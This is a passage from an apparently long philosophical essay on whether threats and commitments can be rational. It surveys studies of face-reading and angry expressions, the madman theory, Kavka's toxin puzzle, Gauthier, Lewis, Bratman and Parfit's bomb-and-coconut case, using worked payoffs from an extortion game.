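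Observers who saw photographs picked the rejecter almost 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The version van Leeuwen and colleagues published in 2018 describes this as 10% better than random guessing. Observers who saw silent videos were right only 51.7% of the time, which could have been chance, even though the videos contained more information. Whether they saw photographs or videos, observers did better on the quarter of rejecters who became angriest, picking about 60% of them correctly.

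The researchers also found that rejecters tended to have less symmetrical faces. Observers would have been right in 69% of cases if they had always picked the less symmetrical face as the rejecter's, so they may have missed a useful clue. But there were only 20 rejecters, so the pattern may not hold in another group.

An accuracy of 55% is too low to protect many people. If 20 in 69 responders reject low offers, and proposers judge faces correctly 55% of the time, about a third of the people who look like rejecters will reject, compared with a quarter of the others. Both figures are below the 3/7 needed to make the low offer unprofitable. In the extortion game, judgements this unreliable would affect an adversary's decision only if between about 58% and 67% of victims were refusers. The adversary would threaten everyone if there were fewer refusers, and nobody if there were more.

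People may be somewhat better at judging whether someone will cooperate. Van Leeuwen and colleagues survey 17 studies of cooperation, trust and bargaining, and describe the reported accuracy as typically modest but significant. In one, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let students talk before playing a prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict one another's choices. Conversation gives people evidence that a face does not, such as promises. Efferson and Vogt (2013) showed people only men's faces and found that this did not help them predict trustworthiness accurately.

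Smiles have produced mixed results too. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews an experiment in which strangers talked before a prisoner's dilemma while a camera recorded their faces. Players who smiled more, whether the smiles were genuine or forced, were more likely to cooperate. However, their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. They may not have trusted the smiles, or may have seen a chance to exploit a cooperator.

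### Does looking angry help?

In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), Reed, DeScioli and Steven Pinker studied visible anger. According to an Association for Psychological Science press release, *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, 870 people decided online how to divide $1. Before making an offer, each saw a written demand for either 50% or 70% of the money and a video of the supposed responder, always the same actress, looking angry or neutral.

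The angry face increased offers only when she demanded 70%. A threat to reject anything less than half was already believable, so an angry face added nothing. This fits the theory that anger makes doubtful threats more credible. If the face had simply frightened people or made them generous, it should have raised offers in both cases.

The experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that angry expressions are honest signals. The actress was posing and, as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, never had to make a real decision. The result shows that a person can gain by looking angry, even by faking it. Proposers also offered more after seeing the angry face when told that it belonged to a typical responder, not their own partner. This suggests that the face influenced their general idea of what responders would accept.

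Anger may also signal physical strength. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* cites research by Sell and colleagues on American students, in which stronger men were more prone to anger and reported more success in conflicts. An extortioner facing an angry victim may fear injury as well as refusal. But fear of injury can't explain why people gave in to an actress in an online game with $1 at stake.

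The target of the anger also matters. *Shall I Show My Emotions?* describes research in which negotiators conceded more when the other side was angry about their offer, but not when the anger was aimed at them personally. In ultimatum games, people were less likely to accept offers from proposers with angry faces. A victim may therefore be more likely to refuse an extortioner who looks furious.

*Anger Expression in Negotiation* notes that displays of anger can also put people off dealing with someone again. Similarly, Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a proposer who can choose a responder will prefer one who is less likely to reject offers. This is a drawback for a trader, because someone who is glad to be avoided by extortionists may still need customers and a landlord.

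Stating a threat may make people more willing to carry it out. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which threats work through beliefs and emotions, and an experiment in which communicated threats increased costly punishment and deterred exploitation. This may be because people who have made a threat expect better treatment and get angrier when they don't receive it. If so, making a threat can partly commit a person to carrying it out, at least if they anger easily.

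### The madman theory

If anger can make a threat believable, a reputation for madness might do so too. Schelling remarked in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In his 1959 lecture *The Political Uses of Madness*, Ellsberg discussed how Hitler had gained from seeming reckless enough to start a war.

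The name "Madman Theory" comes from Richard Nixon. *Emotions*, a set of notes on behavioural economics, quotes him describing the theory to his aide H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice and put pressure on North Vietnam. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) found no sign that this worked.

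A mad threatener has the same weakness as an unreliable automatic device, since both may harm a victim who has paid. In the extortion game, the victim pays only if refusing raises the chance of harm by more than 0.6 compared with paying.

General madness tends to make an adversary more likely to harm a victim, whether the victim refuses or pays. If an adversary seems 90% likely to harm a victim who refuses and 40% likely to harm one who pays, the victim does better to refuse. An adversary that seems sane except for an obsession with this one demand might be only 70% likely to punish a refusal, but if it would never harm a victim who pays, the victim gives in.

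Roseanne McManus drew a similar distinction in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). A leader can seem mad because he has extreme preferences or because he doesn't weigh consequences at all. Either kind of madness can be limited to one situation or extend to everything he does. She argued that extreme preferences about a particular issue help most in bargaining. She illustrated this with Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, but four well-known cases can't test the argument.

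She later studied the question statistically in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), using a measure of which leaders had a reputation for madness. Such a reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general. It sometimes hurt leaders in crises as well, though it could help under certain conditions. However, a leader may acquire the reputation because his country is always in conflict, which would make the reputation look more harmful than it is.

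Survey experiments avoid that difficulty by assigning the description of a leader at random. Joshua Schwartz ran five of them for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found that apparent madness gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign opponents but significant disadvantages at home. This result is more favourable to the theory than most earlier research. Still, people answering a survey about an imaginary crisis have much less at stake than a government in a real one.

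These studies are about leaders who make threats. Potential victims can also gain from madness if it makes them indifferent to threats. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Being unpredictable is not enough, because a bound adversary still gains 1 on average by threatening a victim who seems equally likely to pay or refuse. The victim then loses 8 on average, which is worse than always paying.

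## Can a rational agent sincerely threaten what it will have no reason to do?

In the extortion game, an adversary with neither a temper nor a binding device can still try to form a sincere intention to do the harm if the victim refuses. If it succeeded and the victim could tell, the victim would pay. But the adversary knows that after a refusal it would get −1 by backing down and −3 by doing the harm. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent that knows this can form the intention, and whether it should act on the intention if the threat fails.

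The dispute grew out of nuclear strategy. As Kroon (1996) recounts in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, some strategists in the 1950s held that it would be suicidal, and therefore irrational, to fight a full-scale nuclear war, but not necessarily irrational to seriously threaten one.

### Kavka's deterrence case

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a country whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. The country fears that its enemy would discover a bluff through leaks or spies, but is confident that a real intention to retaliate would deter an attack. If deterrence failed, retaliation would punish the enemy's leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world. It would also kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

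Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things.

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. That intention would very probably deter the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the offence, or less.
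4. If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose an attack on a country and the country's retaliation would each kill 100 million people. The chance of an attack is one in two if the country does not intend to retaliate and one in 100 if it does, so forming the intention reduces the expected number of deaths from 50 million to 2 million. Kavka assumes that when so much is at stake, people ought to do whatever has the best expected results, provided that the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. The country therefore ought to form the intention, even though acting on it would be wrong.

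This conflicts with what he calls the wrongful intentions principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Ordinary judgements strongly support the principle. A man who sets out to murder someone and fails only because the victim has a heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. Conditional intentions look no better. If a man intends to kill his neighbour should the neighbour insult him again, the neighbour's politeness does not excuse him. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence, because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people.

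Kavka replies that, under the principle, we judge an intention only by the act intended. This usually works, because most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention affects other people directly, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. Someone who forms it may have no desire to retaliate.

A further paradox is that a good and rational person cannot form the intention to retaliate. Someone who saw conclusive moral reasons against retaliating would not be good if they didn't treat those reasons as conclusive, and would be irrational if they did but were still disposed to retaliate. A vengeful person can form the intention. So only someone less good can do the right thing here, which contradicts the common assumption that the right act in any situation is whatever a good person would do.

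It seems to follow that a good person ought to make himself worse, which contradicts the common belief that deliberately becoming less virtuous is always wrong. Kavka suggests that he could enter a re-education programme that would make him value retribution above innocent lives, much as a lazy student might enrol at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. He would then be leaving the decision whether to retaliate to his own future self, rather than to a vengeful agent or an automatic device as Schelling's threateners do.

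Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, since a justified act would preserve it. Kavka answers that a person can be justified in starting a process that makes him less virtuous later. He also argues that trying to corrupt oneself can be worthwhile even if bluffing seems easier, because a person can do both and keep bluffing if the corruption fails. When the possible disaster is large enough, even a small improvement in the chance of deterrence is worth having. He adds that someone who is already vengeful may have a duty not to reform, because reform would remove the deterrent.

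Real situations of this kind are probably rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. But a single possible case would refute a principle that is meant to hold without exception.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if the scanner finds it, the money will be in the bank by ten the next morning. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The case involves no enemy or moral question, and the intention is unconditional.

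In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person receives a million dollars if a brain scanner detects at midnight that he intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him ill for a day, which most people would gladly accept for the money. But by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. He can see this in advance, so he expects not to drink. If he plans to change his mind after midnight, he doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner won't detect the intention he needs.

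The contract rules out the devices that would solve the problem, such as hiring a hitman to enforce the drinking, or agreeing to give one's assets to a hated political party if one doesn't drink. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms, so the person has to form the intention simply by deciding.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than commands people can give themselves at will. The million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it is no reason to drink it. He compares intentions with beliefs, which evidence constrains in a similar way. A person offered a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat would have good reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it.

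Kavka allows that a promise to oneself could help someone who takes pride in never releasing himself from such promises. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) discusses this idea alongside George Ainslie's "private side bets", in which a person might stake his confidence in all his future resolutions on keeping this one. If he would lose that confidence by not drinking the toxin, he has an ordinary reason to drink it, and the puzzle disappears for him. But if he can cancel the promise without losing anything, he has gained no new reason. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* argues that the appeal to self-promises fails.

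In the toxin puzzle, a person has to decide whether to drink the toxin after the intention to drink it has earned them a million dollars, whereas in deterrence, a threatener has to decide whether to retaliate only after the threat has failed.

### If the intention is rational, is the act?

David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he describes the method of deliberation he had been defending. Before making a threat, the agent weighs the possible gains and losses by their probabilities. If the threat fails, the agent checks that calculation, and carries out the threat if the calculation was right given what the agent knew at the time and nothing unforeseen has happened.

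In the extortion game, an adversary that thinks the victim is 90% likely to pay expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.2 from a sincere threat, so making the threat is rational. If the victim refuses, Gauthier's 1984 argument implies that carrying out the threat is rational too, even though backing down would save the adversary 2. Gauthier thought nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the actions it required.

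In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) sees no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. The adversary gains 4.2 on average by forming the intention, and loses 2 by acting on it instead of backing down. Lewis claims that it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior", and accepts that the right act may therefore cause the wrong one.

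Lewis also considers an argument on Gauthier's side. An intention seems to include some desire to do the thing intended, because muttering "I shall" is not enough to produce an intention. A person would therefore have to give himself a desire that retaliation would satisfy in order to intend to retaliate, and retaliating would then be rational. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with everything else the person wanted.

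For example, if the adversary in the extortion game has come to value revenge enough, doing the harm is rational judged by its new payoffs alone. On Lewis's account, whether the act is rational in any fuller sense depends on whether revenge fits with the adversary's other aims or is an isolated craving it acquired for the purpose.

Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a precommitment ensures that the agent will carry out its threats. In the extortion game, the figure of 4.2 is correct only if the victim takes the threat seriously. The victim has no reason to do so if they know that the adversary can back down and would do better by it. Gauthier needed to show that a rational agent would carry out the threat without being bound to, and he can't show this by pointing to the benefits of appearing bound.

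Lewis explains why forming the intention to carry out a threat would be useful, but not how an agent could form it. An agent that agrees with Lewis expects to back down, so it cannot form the intention just by deciding to. It has to change itself some other way, as Kavka's good man does with his re-education programme.

Lewis also asks how to judge the officers who stand ready to launch nuclear missiles. If the paradox applied to them, they would be protecting their country as well as possible while being prepared to massacre millions for nothing but revenge. He declines to give a single verdict on such people, saying that they do right but would do wrong if they launched. He compares them to someone who sells his soul to the Devil to save seven others, and so becomes both a hero and a hater of God. Lewis thinks Christians should reject that bargain as impossible. He likewise denies that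 the paradox has anything to do with the deterrence the United States actually practised.

### Why assurances are easier than threats

By 1994, Gauthier had concluded that threats and promises need different treatment. He starts from a story, adapted from David Hume, in which two farmers would both do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return, and he is good at telling whether people are sincere. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he does not care about his neighbour.

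Once the neighbour has helped him, the farmer would only lose by returning the help. If he considers only the future consequences of his choice, he won't return it. He knows this, so he can't sincerely assure the neighbour that he will. The neighbour therefore doesn't help, and both farmers harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly. He argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who believes he has good reason to return the help can give a sincere assurance that he will, and so gets help with his harvest.

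An opponent might say that returning the help is still irrational, but that the farmer should persuade himself it is rational because he would benefit from believing so. Gauthier thinks this treats action too much like belief. A belief can be useful but false, because truth doesn't depend on anyone's aims. He sees no similar standard for actions, and judges them only by how well the agent's way of deliberating serves the agent's aim. Someone who thinks an act is rational only if it will make things go best from now on can accept everything Gauthier says about the advantages of being trustworthy and still deny that returning the help is rational.

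Gauthier thinks a person should keep an assurance if, and only if, keeping it leaves him at least as well off as he would have been had he not given it. On this test, someone who promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting a vital job interview, should break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something worth at least that much to him should pay, even if the seller would have accepted $50 and he could get away with not paying. Nobody would sell to a person who refused to pay whenever he realised he could have made a lower offer.

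Gauthier compares assurances with threats by telling a second story about two farms on the same lane. The neighbour, who lives further from the road, has always helped maintain the stretch they both use. He now plans to stop, because the first farmer needs that stretch and would maintain it alone. The first farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the neighbour stops anyway, the first farmer must choose between a ruined lane and doing all the work himself. The table ranks the outcomes for the first farmer.

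| Situation | If he had made no commitment | If he keeps his commitment | If he breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, after the neighbour has helped | Harvests alone (worst) | Returns the help (second best) | Keeps the benefit and gives nothing back (best) |
| Lane, after the neighbour has stopped | Maintains it alone (second best) | Lets it decay (worst) | Maintains it alone (second best) |

On Gauthier's new account, the farmer can sincerely give the harvest assurance because keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. He cannot sincerely make the lane threat, since carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

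The toxin passes the same test, because getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither. Gauthier concludes that the person should drink it. He argues that many people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that would earn them the money. Deciding to drink it would get the same result without the uncomfortable night. But a person strapped to a couch makes no choice in the morning, so the comparison shows that it would be worth being someone who is going to drink, which Lewis could accept, but not that drinking is rational for someone free to refuse. Gauthier anticipates this reply and answers that a theory on which rational people must find ways around their own rationality is worse than one on which they needn't.

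In the extortion game, an adversary that follows Gauthier's 1994 test cannot sincerely make a one-off threat, even if it is 90% sure the victim will pay. If the victim refuses, carrying out the threat leaves the adversary with −3, which is worse than the 0 it would have had by making no threat.

A victim's declaration that it will not pay fails the test in the same way if a bound adversary threatens the victim anyway, because refusing then leaves the victim worse off than if it had declared nothing.

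Schelling's kidnapped prisoner is in a better position than someone making a threat. If he promises not to inform on his kidnapper and goes free, keeping quiet leaves him better off than if he had never promised. On Gauthier's account, a rational prisoner could therefore make the promise sincerely, though the kidnapper would still have to be able to tell that he was sincere.

### Bad luck, policies and apocalyptic threats

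Gauthier gives another example in which this test seems too strict. Two people again consider helping each other, but chance will determine how much the one who helps second benefits. He must give his assurance before he knows how much that will be.

| What happens | First helper's payoff | Second helper's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 9 | 5 |
| Both help, with good luck (80% likely) | 10 | 8 |
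| Both help, with bad luck (20% likely) | 10 | 0 |
| Only the first helps | 0 | 10 |

If the second helper gives an unconditional assurance and keeps it, he expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than the 5 he gets without help, so the assurance looks worth giving. But if his luck is bad, keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5, and by Gauthier's test he should break it.

The second helper could sincerely promise to help only if his luck is good. The first helper would then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is less than the 9 he gets if neither helps, so he refuses. As a result, the second helper gets 5 when he could have expected 6.4.

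Gauthier's 1984 method would solve this problem, because the second helper would look back at the figure of 6.4 and keep his word. Gauthier later rejected that method because an agent whose threat has failed has new information. It believed that making the threat was the best course and now knows that it was not. This is true even if the agent expected the threat to fail and made it only because success would have been so valuable. A farmer whose neighbour has helped him has not learnt that giving his assurance was the wrong course, because it got him the help he wanted.

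His solution is to judge each act as part of a policy. Suppose the second helper adopts a policy of giving and keeping such assurances, and expects five similar exchanges. If the first goes badly, he gets 0 from it and expects 6.4 from each of the other four. The total of 25.6 is more than the 25 he would get without the policy, so keeping his word is still rational. With only four exchanges, he would expect 19.2 with the policy and 20 without it, so he would break his word.

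Threats can become rational in the same way. Gauthier's example is a firm with a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut prices. Retaliation may lose money in a particular case, even allowing for reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, an extortioner who threatens 100 victims still profits overall if 40 refuse, so it has reason to carry out the threat against each of them. If 70 refuse, it loses overall, so it has no reason to carry out its threats.

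A policy can also justify a victim's refusals. Suppose ten bound adversaries would each threaten a victim known to pay, who would lose 60 in total. If a policy of refusing deters seven of them, the victim loses 30 instead, and so has reason to refuse the other three.

Gauthier's account goes further than the argument from reputation. In Selten's chain-store game, a chain that only looks ahead will share the last town if a competitor enters. Suppose the chain has kept competitors out of the first 19 towns and earned 95. Fighting in the last town would leave it with 95, still far more than the 40 it would have earned by sharing every town. On Gauthier's account the chain fights, and a competitor who knows this stays out. A critic will object that the chain keeps its 95 whatever it does, so it should share and earn another 2. The same argument can be made against drinking the toxin once the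 million dollars is in the bank.

Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. Suppose an extortioner threatens 50 victims, each of whom has a 1% chance of refusing and otherwise pays 5, and carrying out a threat would lose the extortioner 400. Each threat is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 400 = 0.95 on average, so the policy looks profitable in advance. But if one victim refuses, the other 49 can pay at most 245 between them, which doesn't cover the loss. The extortioner would then do better to abandon the policy, and because it can foresee this, it cannot sincerely adopt the policy in the first place. By this standard, a rational country could not sincerely threaten nuclear retaliation that would lead to its own destruction.

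Gauthier admits that this limit may prevent a rational agent from making a threat that would have saved it. This weakens his case against his opponents, since he had criticised their theory for making rationality an obstacle to the agent's aims. He concludes that no theory can make an agent's choices look best from every point in time. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) tests Gauthier's theories by Gauthier's own standard of how well obeying a theory would advance the agent's aims. He finds problems with both the 1984 and 1994 versions.

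The results also depend on how much one counts as a single policy. The extortioner who loses 60 by threatening might run a profitable protection racket elsewhere and count both as one policy. It would then have a reason to carry out the losing threats, although it would do better to keep only the racket.

Gauthier suspects that threats might never be rational if everyone were fully rational, because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting. Policies of threatening may therefore depend on people who give in when they shouldn't.

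### Resolute choice and regret

Cases involving nuclear threats and toxins are unusual, but people often make plans they will later want to abandon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers to spend the money on a small indulgence. Each choice seems reasonable when she makes it, but together they ruin her plan.

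A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want later and makes only plans she expects to follow. This is backward induction applied to oneself. It prevents her from relying on plans she will abandon, but it does not help her save unless she can bind herself.

Edward McClennen proposed an alternative called resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then follows it, even if she would choose differently when considering the later decision on its own. McClennen defended this on practical grounds, since resolute people can get the benefits of commitment without having to use binding devices.

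A resolute person drinks the toxin and is a million dollars richer. If she ranks plans only by how they look at the start, she also retaliates after a failed threat, because "threaten, and retaliate if necessary" looked best then. Gauthier's 1984 view has the same consequence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) object that this "strong resolution" leaves the agent too little to decide when the time comes, and makes her more like a machine locked into a plan. A defender could limit resoluteness to plans that still leave the agent better off than a sophisticated chooser would have been. The agent would then drink the toxin but not carry out a single failed threat, as on Gauthier's 1994 view.

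In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman emphasises that people make plans because they have limited resources for deliberation and need to coordinate with others. It therefore makes sense for them to have habits of not reconsidering their decisions. Someone with such a habit may carry out a plan without asking whether it is still best. However, Bratman wants to avoid "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's term for following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better.

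In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, from the late 1990s, Bratman discusses what people should do if they reconsider a plan. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman finds resolute choice too restrictive, because it prevents people from responding to a new evaluation of their options. But sophisticated choice can't explain why people are sometimes right to keep a plan they would now prefer to break.

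Bratman's answer is a no-regret condition. As the MIT notes state it, when the plan is over, the person will be glad if she kept to it and will regret it if she abandoned it. The saver meets this condition, because in retirement she will be glad if she saved and sorry if she didn't. She therefore has reason to save even while she is tempted to spend.

The plan to drink the toxin fails the test. Once someone has won the money, drinking would bring a day of pain and no benefit, and he would not regret pouring the toxin away. He would regret failing to win the million, but the test concerns only whether to keep an intention already formed. Bratman also accepts a principle linking the intention to the act, so a person who expects to have good reason to abandon the plan cannot rationally form it. Bratman's rational person, like Kavka's, therefore doesn't get the money.

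Retaliation fails for the same reason. An adversary that does the harm after a refusal ends with −3, and will wish it had backed down and ended with −1. Bratman's test can help people cooperate with their own future selves, but it does not make the farmer who retires to Florida trustworthy, because he does not care about his neighbour and won't regret leaving him to harvest alone.

The following table shows what each view implies for an agent who is free to choose, has nothing else at stake, and has somehow formed the intention.

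| View | Drink the toxin? | Carry out a failed threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka and Lewis | No | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes, if making it was rational |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Yes | Only under a policy that is worthwhile overall |
| Strong resolute choice | Yes | Yes, if the plan was best at the start |
| Bratman | No | No |

However, regret may be the wrong test. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and argues that commitment depends on trusting oneself. Hinchman (2017) develops a similar view in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, where the regret that matters is regret at having trusted one's earlier intention. Someone ill from the toxin might well wonder why he had trusted his intention to drink it, but he might also think that only someone who trusted such intentions could have won the money.

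For a victim of extortion, these theories describe how an adversary might think. An unbound adversary that reasons as Kavka or Bratman recommends will back down after a refusal, so the victim can safely refuse. A strongly resolute adversary will do the harm after a refusal even without a binding device, so the victim would do better to pay. An adversary therefore gains by seeming resolute whether or not it is, because the victim usually cannot observe its intentions directly.

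## Is it rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire?

Suppose a victim in the extortion game has trained itself never to pay, because it expects most adversaries to notice and leave it alone. One adversary, already bound to do the harm if the victim refuses, makes a threat anyway. The victim will lose 10 by refusing but only 6 by paying. Gauthier and Derek Parfit agreed that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but disagreed about whether it is then rational to act on it.

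### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier set out his theory most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was mainly interested in promises, and wanted to show that a self-interested person has reason to keep an agreement even when she would gain by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two people get 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, but someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever will benefit her most from now on, so she defects, and nobody who knows this will cooperate with her.

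A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people who share her disposition, and otherwise does what is best for herself. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, explains why this disposition looks attractive. Other constrained maximisers cooperate with her, but would not cooperate with a straightforward maximiser. Unlike someone who cooperates with everyone, she also avoids being exploited by cheats.

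Gauthier applies maximising to dispositions instead of single acts. A disposition is rational if a person can expect their life to go best by having it, given how other people will respond to it. An act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. On this theory, a constrained maximiser acts rationally when she keeps a promise and gets 3, even though breaking it would have got her 5.

One objection is that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and cheat whenever it was safe. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly read their dispositions, so others will sometimes spot a cheat.

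How accurately others must judge a person's trustworthiness for it to benefit her depends on the payoffs. Suppose her partner moves first and cooperates if he judges her trustworthy. If he judges correctly with probability *t*, a trustworthy person expects 3*t* + (1 − *t*), and a cheat expects 5(1 − *t*) + *t*. The trustworthy person expects more only when *t* is above 2/3. If people judged correctly only 55% of the time, about as often as van Leeuwen and colleagues' observers picked out rejecters from photographs, a trustworthy person would expect 2.1 and a cheat 2.8. Gauthier's argument therefore works best among people who know each other well.

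According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier later stopped claiming that people cannot deceive one another. Gauthier suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would probably outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have got away with breaking. Parfit asks what those benefits are if insincere promises work just as well. Peace of mind might be one, but he doubts that it is enough. For the rest of the argument he lets Gauthier assume that deception is impossible.

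### The robber and the drug

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests the inference from rational dispositions to rational acts with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who will need at least 15 minutes to arrive. The robber orders the man to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

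Opening the safe is dangerous because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car to the police. Refusing is also dangerous because he may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man has read *The Strategy of Conflict* and has a drug within reach that will make him very irrational for a short time.

He drinks it and is soon reeling around the room. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he is in no state to write down a number plate.

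Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory. The man might hurt himself or his children before it wears off, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the risk of leaving himself open to the robber's threats. His actions while drugged are still very irrational. It would also be irrational for him to bring himself back to his senses while the robber is in the house. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, yet still irrational to act on it. He calls this "rational irrationality".

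Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour convinces the robber, so it does him good and is rational on any theory. In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit answers by changing the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The behaviour then has no further use. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier's theory still counts these acts as rational, as long as they do less harm than the drug does good. But the man is trying to frustrate his own aims, and even Hume, who asked very little of rational action, required people to be trying to achieve theirs.

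Gauthier also suggested that odd verdicts don't count against his view, because "rationality" is a technical term in this debate. Parfit said he was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's claim would be trivial if it only gave the word a new meaning.

Gauthier could narrow his theory to people who can still reason, since a man who has drugged himself into irrationality is arguably not making choices at all. This reply doesn't work for Parfit's other main example, because the person in it thinks clearly throughout.

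### The bomb and the coconut

Two men share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One is a threat-fulfiller, disposed always to carry out his threats. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other man his slave by regularly threatening to set it off. The slave would gain nothing by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number. His power is limited only by the need to leave the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in.

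The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. The threat-fulfiller sees that he has changed, and has no reason to make a threat that would get them both killed. There was a small risk that the threat-fulfiller would make one anyway, but the slave's life was wretched enough to justify taking it. Perhaps the slave could become a threat-ignorer only if he believed that ignoring threats is always rational. If so, he had good reason to acquire that belief too.

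Then both men have bad luck. The threat-fulfiller briefly forgets that the other man has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows the threat is real but refuses, and they both die. Parfit later named this case Your Fatal Threat.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but not to refuse the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit is willing to say that the man himself was not irrational, though his act was, because he acted on a belief that it had been rational to acquire. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational, writing "We are unmoved" in *Morals by Agreement*.

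The extortion victim who meets a bound adversary is in the same position with less at stake. The chance of deterring a threat counts in favour of acquiring the disposition to refuse, but by the time the victim has to decide whether to pay, the threat has already been made and the decision only determines whether it loses 6 or 10.

Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, points out that hard cases for Gauthier's theory arise only when somebody misjudges somebody else. If the threat-fulfiller had remembered who he was dealing with, he would have made no threat. Straightforward maximisers miss the benefits of cooperation even when they judge each other perfectly. This is a fair point about how the two theories suit ideal agents, but it is less help to a victim of extortion, because real adversaries do misjudge people and the victim needs to know what to do when they do.

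### Three versions of the principle

Gauthier changed his position in response to Parfit's example. Parfit distinguishes three principles that Gauthier held or might hold about when it is rational to act on a disposition.

- (A) The person acquired it because they reasonably believed that it would make their life go better.
- (B) The person has reason to believe that acquiring it did make their life go better.
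- (C) The person has reason to believe that having it is making their life go better now.

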